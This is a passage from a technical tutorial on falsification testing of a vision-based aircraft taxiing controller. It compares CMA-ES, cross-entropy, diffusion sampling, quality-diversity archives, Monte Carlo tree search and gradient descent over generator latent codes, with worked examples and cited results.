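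To keep the update intact, the tester runs the rollout with the nearest allowed codes but updates from the drawn codes, adding a penalty to the score of α times the squared distance between the two. For example, the candidate (0.9, 0.75) would run as (0.8, 0.75), with a penalty of 0.01α. If typical scores in a batch differ by half a metre, an α of about 50 gives this penalty a similar size.

Alternatively, the tester can search over the normal variable y from the correlated walk and convert it to a code. Every candidate then stays within the range, and a standard normal starting distribution matches the generator's own. A held code of 0.693, the failure threshold in the running example, corresponds to y = 1.5. Beyond y = 3 the code barely changes, so the tester should stop a search whose step size keeps growing there.

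### Noisy scores and parallel rollouts

The same codes normally give the same score, but some setups add randomness, for example by varying the start state or drawing extra generator noise for each frame. This randomness affects CMA-ES only when it changes the ranking of candidates. The two best candidates in the worked generation differ by 0.56. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never swap them, but a standard deviation of 1 would swap them about 35% of the time. The best remedy is to fix the random seed and test any failure under other seeds afterwards. If the seed cannot be fixed, the tester can enlarge the population or average several rollouts per candidate. According to *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, step-size control becomes unreliable when the noise is very strong.

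All candidates in a generation can run at once. At 12 minutes per rollout, as in *ADV3D*, 33 generations of 15 would take nearly 100 hours one rollout at a time and under seven hours in parallel. Using more than 15 processors would not help unless the population also grew. Hansen, Müller and Koumoutsakos (2003) set out to address this limit by making CMA-ES use large populations efficiently, but a population of 60, enough to occupy 60 processors, would leave only eight generations within the budget. The algorithm's own computation is negligible, taking less than a tenth of a millisecond per rollout on a Pentium 4 processor when searching over 40 numbers.

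### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is simpler than CMA-ES, with no evolution paths or separate step size. It draws a large batch of sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring ones, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats.

The cross-entropy method measures the variance of the selected candidates around their own mean, while CMA-ES measures it around the old mean, so the distance between the two means counts as variance. Suppose again that the tester scores only the left edge, and that the cross-entropy method keeps the best third of a very large batch. Each refit moves the mean by 1.09 standard deviations in the direction that matters but also shrinks the standard deviation in that direction to 53% of its previous value. However long the search runs, the moves add up to only 2.3 of the original standard deviations. With independent codes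 in the running example, the aircraft's average final position would stall at 1.6 m, less than halfway to the failure line. From the same selected candidates, the CMA-ES estimate of the variance in that direction rises by 47%.

The tester can start with a wider distribution or blend each fit with the previous one. The method would still be limited because a single normal distribution has only one centre. In the running example, held codes fail between -0.8 and -0.693 and between 0.693 and 0.8. A normal distribution fitted to both groups centres on zero, the safest code. About 10% of its draws within the allowed range fail, compared with 13.4% of uniformly random codes. In practice, a small batch often contains more failures on one side, and the method then settles on that side and misses the other.

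### Diffusion models that generate failures

A diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained one to generate whole disturbance sequences for a requested robustness score. They first trained the model on runs with random disturbances. In each round, they requested scores between the current threshold and failure and simulated the generated sequences. They then lowered the threshold to a low quantile of the new scores and retrained the model on all past runs that scored below it. They aimed to sample failures in proportion to their likelihood rather than find a single worst case.

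They compared it with a cross-entropy method that used two normal distributions and with adaptive stress testing, which they trained by reinforcement learning. The disturbances were sensor errors, not generator codes. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated run close by. The true failures were found by long random simulation.

| Problem | Method | Share of runs that fail | Coverage |
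|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 numbers | Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0 | – |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| F-16 autopilot, 1,200 numbers | Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.41 | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures, but they were nearly all alike. The cross-entropy result on the F-16 varied by 0.41 over five repeats, so some repeats did very well and others found almost nothing. Each method ran 100,000 simulations on these problems, 200 times as many as in the table above. A sampler that uses this many simulations suits a small, fast generator, not a street-scene model that needs minutes per run.

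Later results are less one-sided. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to varying start states and tested a car at a crossroads, with another vehicle approaching from one of four roads. The search chose errors in the other vehicle's sensed position and speed at 23 time steps, for a total of 92 numbers. The cross-entropy method used one normal distribution.

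| Other vehicle comes from | Failures with random errors | Cross-entropy | Diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 0% | 21.3% | – | 0.80 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The diffusion model covered more of the true failures in every case. It had a decisive advantage in failure rate only for the south road. For the north road, its failure rate after 90 hours of training was lower than the cross-entropy method's after about 32. The diffusion model therefore offers little to a tester who needs a few failures quickly, but more to one who wants to know what kinds of failure exist, if these results carry over from sensor errors to latent codes.

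*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) also steers a diffusion model towards failures in closed loop, then uses those failures to retrain the driving policy. The diffusion model generates the paths of other vehicles rather than camera images. "Evolution" in the title refers to the retraining.

### Keeping many different failures

Quality-diversity search also aims for variety but without training a generative model. The tester describes each rollout by a few features, divides their range into cells and keeps an archive of the lowest-scoring code sequence found for each cell. The search picks an archived sequence at random, mutates it and runs the result. The new sequence enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores lower than the one there. Sequences compete only with others that produce similar rollouts, so a severe failure in one cell cannot displace a mild one in another.

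In the running example, the features could be the side on which the aircraft strays furthest and the step when it does so. With two sides and four intervals of five steps, the archive has eight cells. The four cells for the first ten steps cannot hold a failure, because even the strongest push does not take the aircraft across the line until step 11. The other four would show that failures exist on both sides, which one run of CMA-ES would not.

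The features should describe what the vehicle did or what the controller saw, not the latent codes. An archive divided by code could fill up with copies of one failure, since distant codes can generate scenes that look alike. Adding cells also leaves fewer rollouts for each one: 500 rollouts average about 62 per cell with eight cells, but only five with 100.

An archive doesn't show how common each failure is, because a cell that one real drive in a million would reach counts as much as a cell that one in ten would reach. To estimate this, the tester needs the likelihood of the codes or a sampler such as the diffusion models above.

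Restarting CMA-ES gives some variety with less computation. De Nobel and colleagues include a repelling mechanism for restarts, intended for problems with several minima. In the running example, two runs started on opposite sides of zero might give enough variety.

### Evolution in software testing

Two software-testing studies from 2026 each contain part of an evolutionary closed-loop search over latent codes. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a tool that tests 12 driving systems in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. An evolutionary algorithm mutates the routes of other vehicles and pedestrians, traffic-light timing and the weather, and can use the smallest distance to another vehicle as its score. It searches over scenario parameters, though the sun settings resemble a generator code for the sun's altitude. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios run in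 a fixed time rose almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators. They show example failures, including a deadlock among three automated cars, but do not yet compare search algorithms systematically.

Merabishvili and colleagues search latent codes for failures in image classifiers, without a vehicle or closed loop, and do not use evolution. Besides the search that blends codes, they tried an even simpler one that pulls a single code towards the average until the classifier changes its answer. On clothing images, it produced 25 valid failures from 93 codes, whereas blending at ψ = 0.6 needed 392 codes for 24. On digits and everyday objects, it did worse than blending at that setting. In the running example, this search could never turn a safe run into a failure, because pulling all the codes towards zero only brings the aircraft closer to the centreline.

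## Monte Carlo tree search over code sequences

Monte Carlo tree search builds a code sequence one code at a time, choosing each code based on the state that the earlier codes produced. Bayesian optimization, evolutionary search and CMA-ES instead choose the whole sequence before the rollout starts. The root of the tree is the start state, each branch is a choice of latent code, and each node is the state the vehicle reaches after the codes on the path from the root. Two sequences that begin with the same five codes share their first five branches, so a rollout of one also gives information about the other.

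Tree search can use its rollouts better than a search over whole sequences. Once a few rollouts with certain opening codes take the aircraft towards the edge, the search tries more continuations of that opening. It can't reach any failure that a search over whole sequences couldn't, because the start state and the codes already determine every later state.

### One iteration

Each iteration starts at the root and moves down the tree. At a node s, the search takes the code z with the largest value of

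```
Q(s, z) + c sqrt( ln N(s) / N(s, z) )
```

Q(s, z) is the average return of the rollouts that used code z at this node. The return is the robustness score with its sign reversed, so a high return means the vehicle came close to failing. The stress-testing reward can also serve as the return. N(s) counts the visits to the node, and N(s, z) counts those that took code z. The square root is large for codes the search has rarely tried, so the search occasionally retries them even if their first results were poor. The constant c has to suit the scale of the scores. If scores differ by about a metre, a c of 1 is reasonable, but with penalties in the hundreds it would have almost no effect.

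When the search reaches a node with an untried code, it adds that code as a new child. It then completes the rollout with random codes, which is the "Monte Carlo" part, and updates every branch on the path with the return q:

```
N(s, z) ← N(s, z) + 1
Q(s, z) ← Q(s, z) + ( q - Q(s, z) ) / N(s, z)
```

The second line keeps a running average. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists averaging among the features that distinguish tree search from older game-playing methods, which pass the best achievable value up the tree. Averaging suits failure search less well, because one failing run is enough. A branch with one severe failure and nine harmless runs can have a lower average than a branch with ten near misses. The most severe failure may also occur in a random continuation that the tree never stores. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore record the best complete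 sequence separately and return it at the end.

### Five iterations by hand

If each code in the running example can be -0.8, 0 or 0.8, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences over 20 steps. To keep the example short, the search chooses a code only at steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 and holds it in between, which leaves 81 sequences. It tries each code once at the root, and c is 1.

| Iteration | Codes chosen in the tree | Random continuation | Furthest from centre | Score |
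|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.8 | 0.8, 0, -0.8 | 2.06 m | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.8 | 1.61 m | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 2.53 m | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.8, -0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 2.06 m | 1.44 |
| 5 | -0.8, -0.8 | none | 3.55 m | -0.05 |

After three iterations, every code at the root has one visit, so the code with the best return, 0.8, wins. The fourth iteration adds a child below it, which happens to be -0.8, and the result lowers the average return for 0.8 from -0.97 to -1.21. The formula now gives

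```
-0.8:   -1.44 + 1.18 = -0.26
 0:     -1.89 + 1.18 = -0.71
 0.8:   -1.21 + 0.83 = -0.38
```

The search switches to -0.8, although the only return for -0.8 so far is worse than the average for 0.8. It adds a second -0.8 below the first, and the aircraft crosses the line at step 11, before the third choice matters.

This shows how the method works but not that it is efficient. Of the 81 sequences, 26 fail, so random sampling would need about three tries to find a failure. When every step has its own choice among the three codes, only about one random sequence in 4,000 fails, so a method better than random sampling would be useful.

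In that case, rollout scores provide little guidance at the root of the tree. A first code of 0.8 moves the aircraft by 0.48 m at step 5 but by less than 2 mm at step 20, because the controller's feedback corrects the deviation. The random codes that follow affect the score much more, so the search needs many rollouts to learn which first code is better.

### Widening the tree for continuous codes

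A latent code normally takes any value in a range, so a node never runs out of untried codes. Without a limit, every iteration would add another child to the root and the tree would never grow past the first step. Progressive widening sets the limit. A node may gain a new child only while

```
number of children < k N(s)^α
```

where k is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the search has to choose among the existing children. As *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search* (2013) describes it, the tree grows deeper at first and then slowly wider.

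The two constants matter a lot when the budget is small. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a root with 500 visits has about 22 children. If visits were spread evenly, each child would have about five children, and each of those two or three. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026), which uses tree search to plan reliability tests, sets k to 3 and α to 0.5. With those values, the root would have 67 children with seven or eight visits each, and nearly every visit to them would add another child. The tree would then cover two of the 20 steps, and the other 18 would be chosen at random. The actual search visits promising branches more often and goes deeper there, but 500 rollouts are still few for 20 free choices.

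Lee and colleagues draw each new child as a random seed, which the simulator turns into a disturbance. This works even when the tester can't set the disturbance directly, for example if a packaged generator draws its own latent codes. However, the order of seeds doesn't reflect how similar their codes are, so the search can't use results from one seed to estimate the value of another that gives nearly the same code.

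### Keeping the image sequence coherent

Choosing codes freely at every step of the tree produces flickering video. The simplest fix is to define each child relative to its parent. In the running example, a child could keep its parent's code or change it by plus or minus 0.2, within the limits. From a first code of 0, the sequence reaches 0.8 after four changes, and the aircraft crosses the line at step 14. For continuous codes, the tester can draw each child from the correlated random walk, starting from the parent's code.

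The random continuation has to follow the same rule. If it used independent codes, the values in the tree would describe image sequences that the tree could never contain. The rule also gives an early choice a lasting effect, because later codes start from it. A node whose code is already 0.8 tends to continue with a sustained push, so its average return is more informative about where that choice leads.

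The tester can also branch only once every few frames, as in the worked example. *Evaluating Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Property Falsification on Hybrid Systems* does this with a finite list of inputs chosen by the user, each held for a fixed time. If the search finds no failure, that result applies only to those inputs and switching times. Held codes also jump at each branching, so the tester should either treat the chosen codes as control points and interpolate between them, or limit how far the code can change at each branching.

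### Pixel noise on the taxiway

In the closest published test, Julian and colleagues (2020) used the taxiing aircraft but searched over pixel noise instead of generator codes. They reduced the noise in each image to one signed number, δ, using Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Given the current image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Marabou can check whether any change of at most |δ| per pixel moves the rudder command by more than a chosen threshold, and produce such a change if one exists. They repeated the check with different thresholds to find the noise that pushed the command furthest in one direction for positive δ and furthest in the other for negative δ.

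The tree search then chose among a few evenly spaced values of δ between -δ_max and δ_max. With two actions per step, the choices were -δ_max and δ_max, and a third action added zero, which gave an image without noise. The aircraft started near the centre of the taxiway, and a run failed if it went more than 10 m off centre within the first 200 m. The results for two actions are below, where a log-likelihood closer to zero means a more likely failure.

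| Limit δ_max | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure | – |
| 0.027 | no failure | – |
| 0.028 | 26 | -125.8 |
| 0.029 | 24 | -123.0 |
| 0.035 | 21 | -147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | -98.1 |

At 0.040, pushing the command the same way at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off the left side. At 0.035 it wasn't enough, but the tree search found a sequence that turned the aircraft to the right and then sharply to the left, across the centreline and off the taxiway. A search that only tried a constant push would have missed this failure, which is a good reason to search over sequences. This benefit doesn't appear in the running example, because a constant push is always the worst case there.

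Julian and colleagues also ran the tree without Marabou. At each step, they drew 5,000 random noise patterns and used the one that changed the network's output most, which took about as long as the Marabou queries. With δ_max at 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 m off centre. This is good evidence for the verification tool, but both versions used a tree. They do not report a comparison with random choices between the two Marabou disturbances, so their results don't show whether the tree was necessary.

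A code search could use this idea without a verification tool. The taxiing generator's code has only two numbers, so a tester could generate images for a grid of codes, say 21 by 21, at the current state and keep the two codes that steer the aircraft furthest left and right. The tree would have two branches per step. Limiting the grid to codes near the parent's would keep the sequence coherent. However, the most extreme commands may come from generator artifacts.

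### Why more choices gave less likely failures

A finer choice of noise strengths led to less likely failures, even though the search could use weak noise wherever it was sufficient. The table shows the results for δ_max = 0.035, along with those of deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method.

| Actions per step | Tree search: steps | Log-likelihood | Deep Q-learning: steps | Log-likelihood |
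|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | -147.9 | 28 | -197.2 |
| 3 | 35 | -215.9 | – | – |
| 4 | 35 | -213.9 | 39 | -252.9 |
| 6 | 46 | -249.5 | 27 | -166.7 |

The larger sets still contain both full-strength disturbances, so the search could have found the 21-step failure in every row. The drop in likelihood therefore comes from the search, not the controller. Julian and colleagues explain that the search also has to cover many weak disturbances, which rarely lead to failure, so it finds longer sequences.

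The contents of those sequences can be inferred from their log-likelihoods. The three-action total is consistent with 30 steps at full strength and five without noise, and the four-action total with 29 at full strength and six weak ones. The six-action failure used full strength in about 31 of its 46 steps. All three needed more strong disturbances than the two-action failure, which had 21, because the weak steps gave the controller time to recover and the search then had to apply strong disturbances again.

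The running example has the same problem. If every code is either -0.8 or 0.8, about one random sequence in 130 fails. Adding 0 as a third choice lowers that to about one in 4,000, and drawing codes uniformly from the whole range lowers it to less than one in 100 million. A tester should therefore start with the extreme codes and look for milder failures only after finding a first failure, for example by running a local search from that sequence.

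The tables give one result per setting, so some differences between rows may be due to chance. Julian and colleagues estimated the random continuations by interpolating between precomputed rollouts, which saved time but made the values in the tree less accurate.

### Learning a policy instead of a tree

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to predict the return of each action from the current state. An update for one state also changes the predictions for similar states, whereas tree search learns about each node separately. This probably explains why deep Q-learning handled six actions better. Still, it found no failure as likely as tree search found with two actions, and it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search.

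In return, the tester gets a policy that works from many start states. Julian and colleagues trained theirs on random starts up to 5 m off centre and up to 20 degrees off the taxiway's heading, while their tree search covered only one start. However, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) describes an earlier version of adaptive stress testing, based on deep reinforcement learning, that needed a separate run for every start state. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) applies another reinforcement learning method, Go-Explore, to the same kind of search.

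A policy could choose the next latent code from the vehicle's state and the previous code. The training time may be worthwhile if one generator and controller need testing from hundreds of start positions, but it is unlikely to be for a single start with a budget of 500 rollouts.

### Hill climbing under the tree

The tree can choose regions of codes and leave the exact values to a local optimizer. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach. It divides each run into three or five intervals and the range of possible inputs into 15 or 16 boxes. A path through the tree assigns boxes to the first few intervals. For each new node, an optimizer such as CMA-ES spends 5 to 15 seconds looking for the lowest robustness score, keeping inputs inside the assigned boxes and leaving later inputs free.

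That score becomes the node's value, and each parent takes the minimum of its children's values instead of the average, so a single low score leads the search to favor the whole path to that node. After 20 to 40 nodes, a final search of up to 300 seconds concentrates on the best path.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight requirements on models of a car's transmission, a fuel controller and a floating robot, with ten trials per requirement. The searches varied input signals such as throttle and brake, not images. The table gives the total number of successes out of 80.

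| Local optimizer | Alone | Under the tree | Under the tree, with widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Nelder-Mead | 30 | 66 | 67 |
| Simulated annealing | 25 | 65 | 69 |

Uniform random sampling succeeded 41 times, more often than two of the three optimizers on their own. The tree helped most where an optimizer tended to get stuck. CMA-ES already explores to some extent, so it gained least. CMA-ES had a time limit of about 900 seconds with or without the tree, but successful searches often took longer with it. On one hard requirement, they averaged 787 seconds with the tree and 209 without it, although the tree raised the number of successful trials from four to seven. Zhang and colleagues chose the tree's settings based on how well they worked on these eight problems, so the gains on a new problem may be smaller.

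A separate test of that requirement varied the number of intervals. With three intervals, no search succeeded. CMA-ES under the tree succeeded in seven of ten trials with five intervals, six of ten with seven, and five of ten with ten. Too few intervals rule out the failure, and too many make it harder to find. The same is true of control points in a code sequence.

For the taxiing generator, the tree could choose one quarter of the code square for each five-second interval, giving 256 paths over 20 seconds, and CMA-ES could choose the codes within those quarters. But if each node's local search took 20 rollouts, a budget of 500 would cover only 25 nodes and leave no rollouts for the final search.

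### Failure search as motion planning

Robots have long planned their movements by growing a tree of reachable positions towards a goal. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) applies this kind of planning to failure search. Each node of the tree is a complete simulated run, including the scene, the vehicle's path and everything its sensor recorded. Each branch changes the scene slightly, and the goal is any run that fails.

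In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered a simulated car along a winding track using a laser-scan image. The search moved three obstacles. In the guided version, 80% of the time the planner expanded the run that had come closest to a collision. Otherwise, it expanded the run whose scene was most similar to a randomly drawn one, which kept the tree from growing in only one direction.

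An obstacle far along the track can't affect the car until the sensor detects it. After moving an obstacle, Elimelech and colleagues therefore compare the new sensor images with those recorded along the old path and restart the simulation at the first difference. The averages over 20 attempts on the longest track were as follows.

| Method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
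| Random scenes | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimization | 156 | 14,411 |
| Tree with random expansion | 197 | 12,673 |
| Tree with guided expansion | 110 | 7,518 |

The guided tree simulated about 68 steps per scene, compared with 91 for random scenes. Reuse therefore reduced simulation per scene by about a quarter, and most of the improvement came from testing fewer scenes. The comparison with Bayesian optimization is inconclusive. If the number of tests varies between attempts as much as it does for random sampling, each average is uncertain by about a fifth, and the gap between 156 and 110 tests could be due to chance. Bayesian optimization also ran with default settings and treated the three identical obstacles as distinct, which made its model harder to fit.

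How much of an earlier simulation a code search could reuse depends on how the codes are arranged. If one code is held for the whole run, changing it alters the first image, so none of the earlier simulation can be reused. With free codes, where each step has its own, a change at step 12 leaves the first 12 images intact. With control points at steps 0, 5, 10, 15 and 19, moving the one at step 15 leaves the codes up to step 10 unchanged, so the simulation can resume from step 10.

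Elimelech and colleagues point out that their method and trees that build a run step by step address different problems. A step-by-step tree needs something that can change during the run, such as noise or a new latent code, and suits requirements that a single bad state can break. Their method works with a scene fixed in advance and also covers requirements such as reaching the end of the track.

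### Saving, restoring and replaying

To continue from a node mid-run, the simulator has to restore everything that affects what happens next. For the taxiing system, this is little more than the aircraft's position and heading, plus the current steering angle if the node falls between two camera images. Other controllers may contain a filter that smooths successive estimates or a network with memory, and their state must be restored too. A generator that uses earlier frames needs those frames or its stored features, and any random number generator must return to the same point in its sequence. If the search restores the vehicle but not the controller's memory, it will explore runs that could never occur.

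The tree can supply part of this history. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) grows a tree inside a learned world model and gives the model each node's history before it predicts the next step. The method plans movements towards a goal rather than searching for failures, but a tester could use the same approach for a generator with memory.

Many simulators can't save their full state. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with an aircraft collision-avoidance system that they received as a compiled program with hidden memory, so they returned to a node by restarting the simulation and replaying the same seeds. A code search can replay the same latent codes if the simulation is deterministic. The tester can check this by running one sequence twice and comparing the paths. The best sequence to use is one that ends close to the failure line, where small differences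 matter most.

Replaying adds less computation when the tree is shallow. If new nodes lie about five steps deep in a 20-step run, restoring a saved state instead would avoid five of the 20 steps, or a quarter of the simulation. At a depth of 15 steps, it would avoid three quarters. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) saves time by running the system under test only once, at the end of each random continuation. This isn't possible with a camera controller, because each new image depends on the controller's previous command.

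## Gradient descent through generator, controller and dynamics

Gradient descent can calculate how the score would change with each latent code from a single rollout, whereas a black-box method has to compare many rollouts. This calculation is possible for the taxiing system because its neural networks and simple equations of motion are all differentiable.

### How a code reaches the score

A change to the code z_t alters the image at step t, which alters the command and the next state. The change in state affects later states through the equations of motion, because an aircraft that has moved off centre stays there unless it steers back. It also alters the next image, and therefore the next command, through the feedback path.

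Write f_x and f_u for the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the command, C_o for the derivative of the command with respect to the image, and G_z and G_x for the derivatives of the image with respect to the code and the state. Then

```
B_t = f_u C_o G_z                (code to image to command)
A_t = f_x + f_u C_o G_x          (motion, plus feedback path)

dx_{t+1}/dz_t = B_t
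dx_T/dz_t     = A_{T-1} A_{T-2} ... A_{t+1} B_t
```

Starting this product from B_t would mean repeating the calculation for every code. Software starts from the score instead. The robustness score depends on the state at a single step s, where the margin is smallest. If λ_s is the derivative of that margin with respect to the state, one backward sweep gives the rest:

```
dr/dz_t = B_tᵀ λ_{t+1}
λ_t     = A_tᵀ λ_{t+1}           for t = s-1, s-2, ..., 0
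```

*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, points out that the computation for a backward sweep does not grow with the number of search variables. But the sweep needs the states of the run in reverse order, so the software has to store or recompute them.

If the tester searches over control points, multiplying by the interpolation weights converts the result into a derivative for each control point.

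### With and without the feedback path

In the running example, a code changes the heading by -3.7 degrees per unit. The two parts of A_t are

```
        motion              feedback path
A_t = [ 1  0.0873 ]   +   [  0      0    ]
      [ 0  1      ]       [ -0.74  -0.44 ]
```

Repeated multiplication by their sum gives the effect of a code on the position k + 1 steps later:

```
-0.323 × 0.79^(k-1) × sin(k × 9.27°) / sin(9.27°)
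```

The sine describes a slow oscillation in which the aircraft swings out and the controller brings it back. Apart from this oscillation, the effect shrinks to about 0.79 times its previous size at each step.

Without the feedback path, the heading error stays at -3.7 degrees and the aircraft drifts a further 0.32 m every second, so the effect grows linearly. The table shows the effect of several codes on the position at step 20, in metres per unit of code.

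| Code at step | Correct effect | Feedback path cut |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | -0.32 | -0.32 |
| 15 | -0.60 | -1.29 |
| 10 | -0.30 | -2.91 |
| 5 | -0.07 | -4.52 |
| 0 | -0.002 | -6.14 |

The cut derivative ranks the first code as the most important, although that code has the smallest nonzero effect. For a held code, it predicts a movement of 61 m per unit instead of 5.05 m. Raising the first code by 0.01 and rerunning the simulation exposes the error, because the correct derivative predicts that the final position will move by 0.02 mm, while the cut one predicts 6 cm.

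*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (You, Liu and Abraham, 2025) cuts the feedback path on purpose when training robots that steer by camera, because the derivative of an image with respect to the state takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper compares the full and reduced gradients on a simulated hopping robot that observes its state directly. The two pointed in broadly the same direction in most cases, and the reduced one was generally longer. The running example shows the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 and a reduced gradient 11 times as long. In the paper's experiments with image-based controllers, including the renderer in the gradient tended to lengthen it and hinder training, and leaving the renderer out gave much better results on hard tasks such as humanoid running.

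You et al. adjust the controller's weights, which act on the command directly. A latent code affects the command only through the image, so a failure search can drop G_x but not G_z. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) mention in *RADIUM* that KING, a method for attacking driving controllers, skips the renderer. This works only when the search changes something other than the image. Their chain rule for environment parameters includes the motion and the feedback path but omits a parameter's direct effect on the image. Applied to latent codes as printed, it would give a derivative of zero for every code. Their software computes derivatives automatically, so this omission need not have affected their experiments.

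A search with the cut derivative would still find the failure in the running example, because all the codes need to move the same way. But most of its changes would be to early codes that have little effect. Ignoring the code limits, the sum of squared codes needed to reach the failure line is nearly six times as large in the cut direction as in the correct one. With normally distributed codes, the loss in log-likelihood is larger by the same factor. The cut derivative also can't direct the search toward a failure like the one Julian and colleagues found, where the aircraft first turned right and then ran off the left side of the taxiway, because without feedback an early push to the right only moves the aircraft to the right.

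### From derivatives to a new code sequence

The search lowers the score plus two penalties, one for unlikely codes and one for abrupt changes between frames:

```
F(z) = r(z) + α Σ |z_t|² / (2 s²) + γ Σ |z_{t+1} - z_t|²
z    ← clip( z - η dF/dz, -0.8, 0.8 )
```

Here s is the standard deviation of the codes and η is the step size. Clipping, or projection, returns each number to the allowed range. For the taxiing generator, whose codes are uniform, α is zero. A tester who already limits the codes with control points or a correlated walk can also drop the smoothness term.

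The running example starts with every code at 0.1, no penalties and η = 1. The aircraft ends 0.51 m off centre, with a score of 2.99. The first update increases each code by the size of its effect on the final position, so the code at step 15 rises from 0.10 to 0.70 while the first code barely changes. The score falls to 0.80. After the second update, clipping sets the codes at steps 11 to 17 to 0.8, and the aircraft fails, 3.66 m off centre at step 20. The search uses three rollouts, two of them with derivatives. This is the best case, because the example is linear and the derivative stays correct however far the codes move, whereas a real generator and controller need smaller steps.

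The last code doesn't affect the score, so it stays at 0.1 and the sequence ends with a jump from 0.75 to 0.1. A small γ removes the jump.

The likelihood penalty can make the search settle before it reaches the failure line. With s = 0.4 and no smoothness term, this happens for any α above about 0.08. A tester can leave the penalty out until the first failure and then look for more likely codes that still fail. In the running example, this ends at a failure with a log-likelihood 17.9 below that of a run of zeros, compared with 22.0 below for a constant code of 0.8.

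The minimum in the score causes two problems for gradient descent. If all codes are zero, the aircraft stays exactly on the centreline, where the absolute value in the score has a corner. Standard software returns a derivative of zero there and the search never moves, so it should start from random codes. The minimum also depends on a single moment of the run. When the codes alternate between 0.8 and -0.8, two of the three codes that affect that moment are already at their limit, so only one can move. The search then works forward through the run a few codes at a time. A soft minimum spreads the derivative over more steps:

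```
r_soft = -(1/κ) ln Σ exp( -κ × margin_t )
```

With κ = 10, a step whose margin is 0.1 m above the smallest still gets 37% of its weight.

Gradient descent goes to whichever failure lies downhill from its start. In the running example, the side the aircraft happens to lean toward determines where it fails, so one search finds only one of the two kinds of failure. Ten random restarts, which can all run in parallel, would find both with a probability of 99.8%.

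### Long runs, chaos and contact

The product of the matrices A_t can shrink or grow exponentially with the length of the run. If each step multiplies a code's effect by 0.79, the effect falls by a factor of more than ten billion over 100 steps. For a failure search, this decay is mostly accurate, because a stable controller does correct old errors. Growth is a bigger problem. If errors grew by 20% per step, a code's effect would be 38 times as large after 20 steps and 80 million times as large after 100, and the derivative would be correct only for changes far too small to be useful.

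Truncation limits the damage by stopping the backward sweep after a fixed number of steps. In the running example, keeping only the codes from step 9 onwards retains 88% of the total effect, and the truncated gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the full one. Truncation keeps the feedback path within the window, so it avoids the mistake shown in the table. It is a poor choice if an early code leads to a failure much later, for instance by sending the vehicle into a different lane.

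Gradients can also become inaccurate without growing. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses joined by springs and calculated the same gradient in single and double precision. The two results agreed almost perfectly for 20 steps, but their cosine similarity fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. The quantity being minimized differed by at most about two parts in 10,000, and the gradient's length did not reveal the problem either. Graphics processors usually work in single precision, so a tester with long rollouts should repeat a few gradients in double precision and truncate at the length where the two start to disagree.

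In a chaotic system, two rollouts that start almost identically have quite different derivatives. Shu and colleagues launched their chain at a wall many times with starting conditions that differed by a millionth. When the chain bounced once and flew off, the spread in the gradients was no larger after hundreds of steps than after 40. When a second wall behind the chain made it bounce repeatedly, the spread grew about seventyfold between steps 40 and 1,300. Averaging such gradients takes so many rollouts that a black-box method can do better, and the survey cites work in which one did.

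Contact is difficult to differentiate through, even in short runs. When a tyre hits a kerb, its speed changes instantly, and a tiny change in steering may decide whether it hits at all. The derivative on one side of the boundary between hitting and missing contains no information about the other side. Engineers can replace the hard contact with a stiff spring, which gives a useful derivative but slightly changes the physics. They can also average the outcome over small random disturbances, which takes more rollouts, or calculate how the moment of impact shifts with the latent code. If the search used softened contact, the tester should confirm each failure with the original dynamics.

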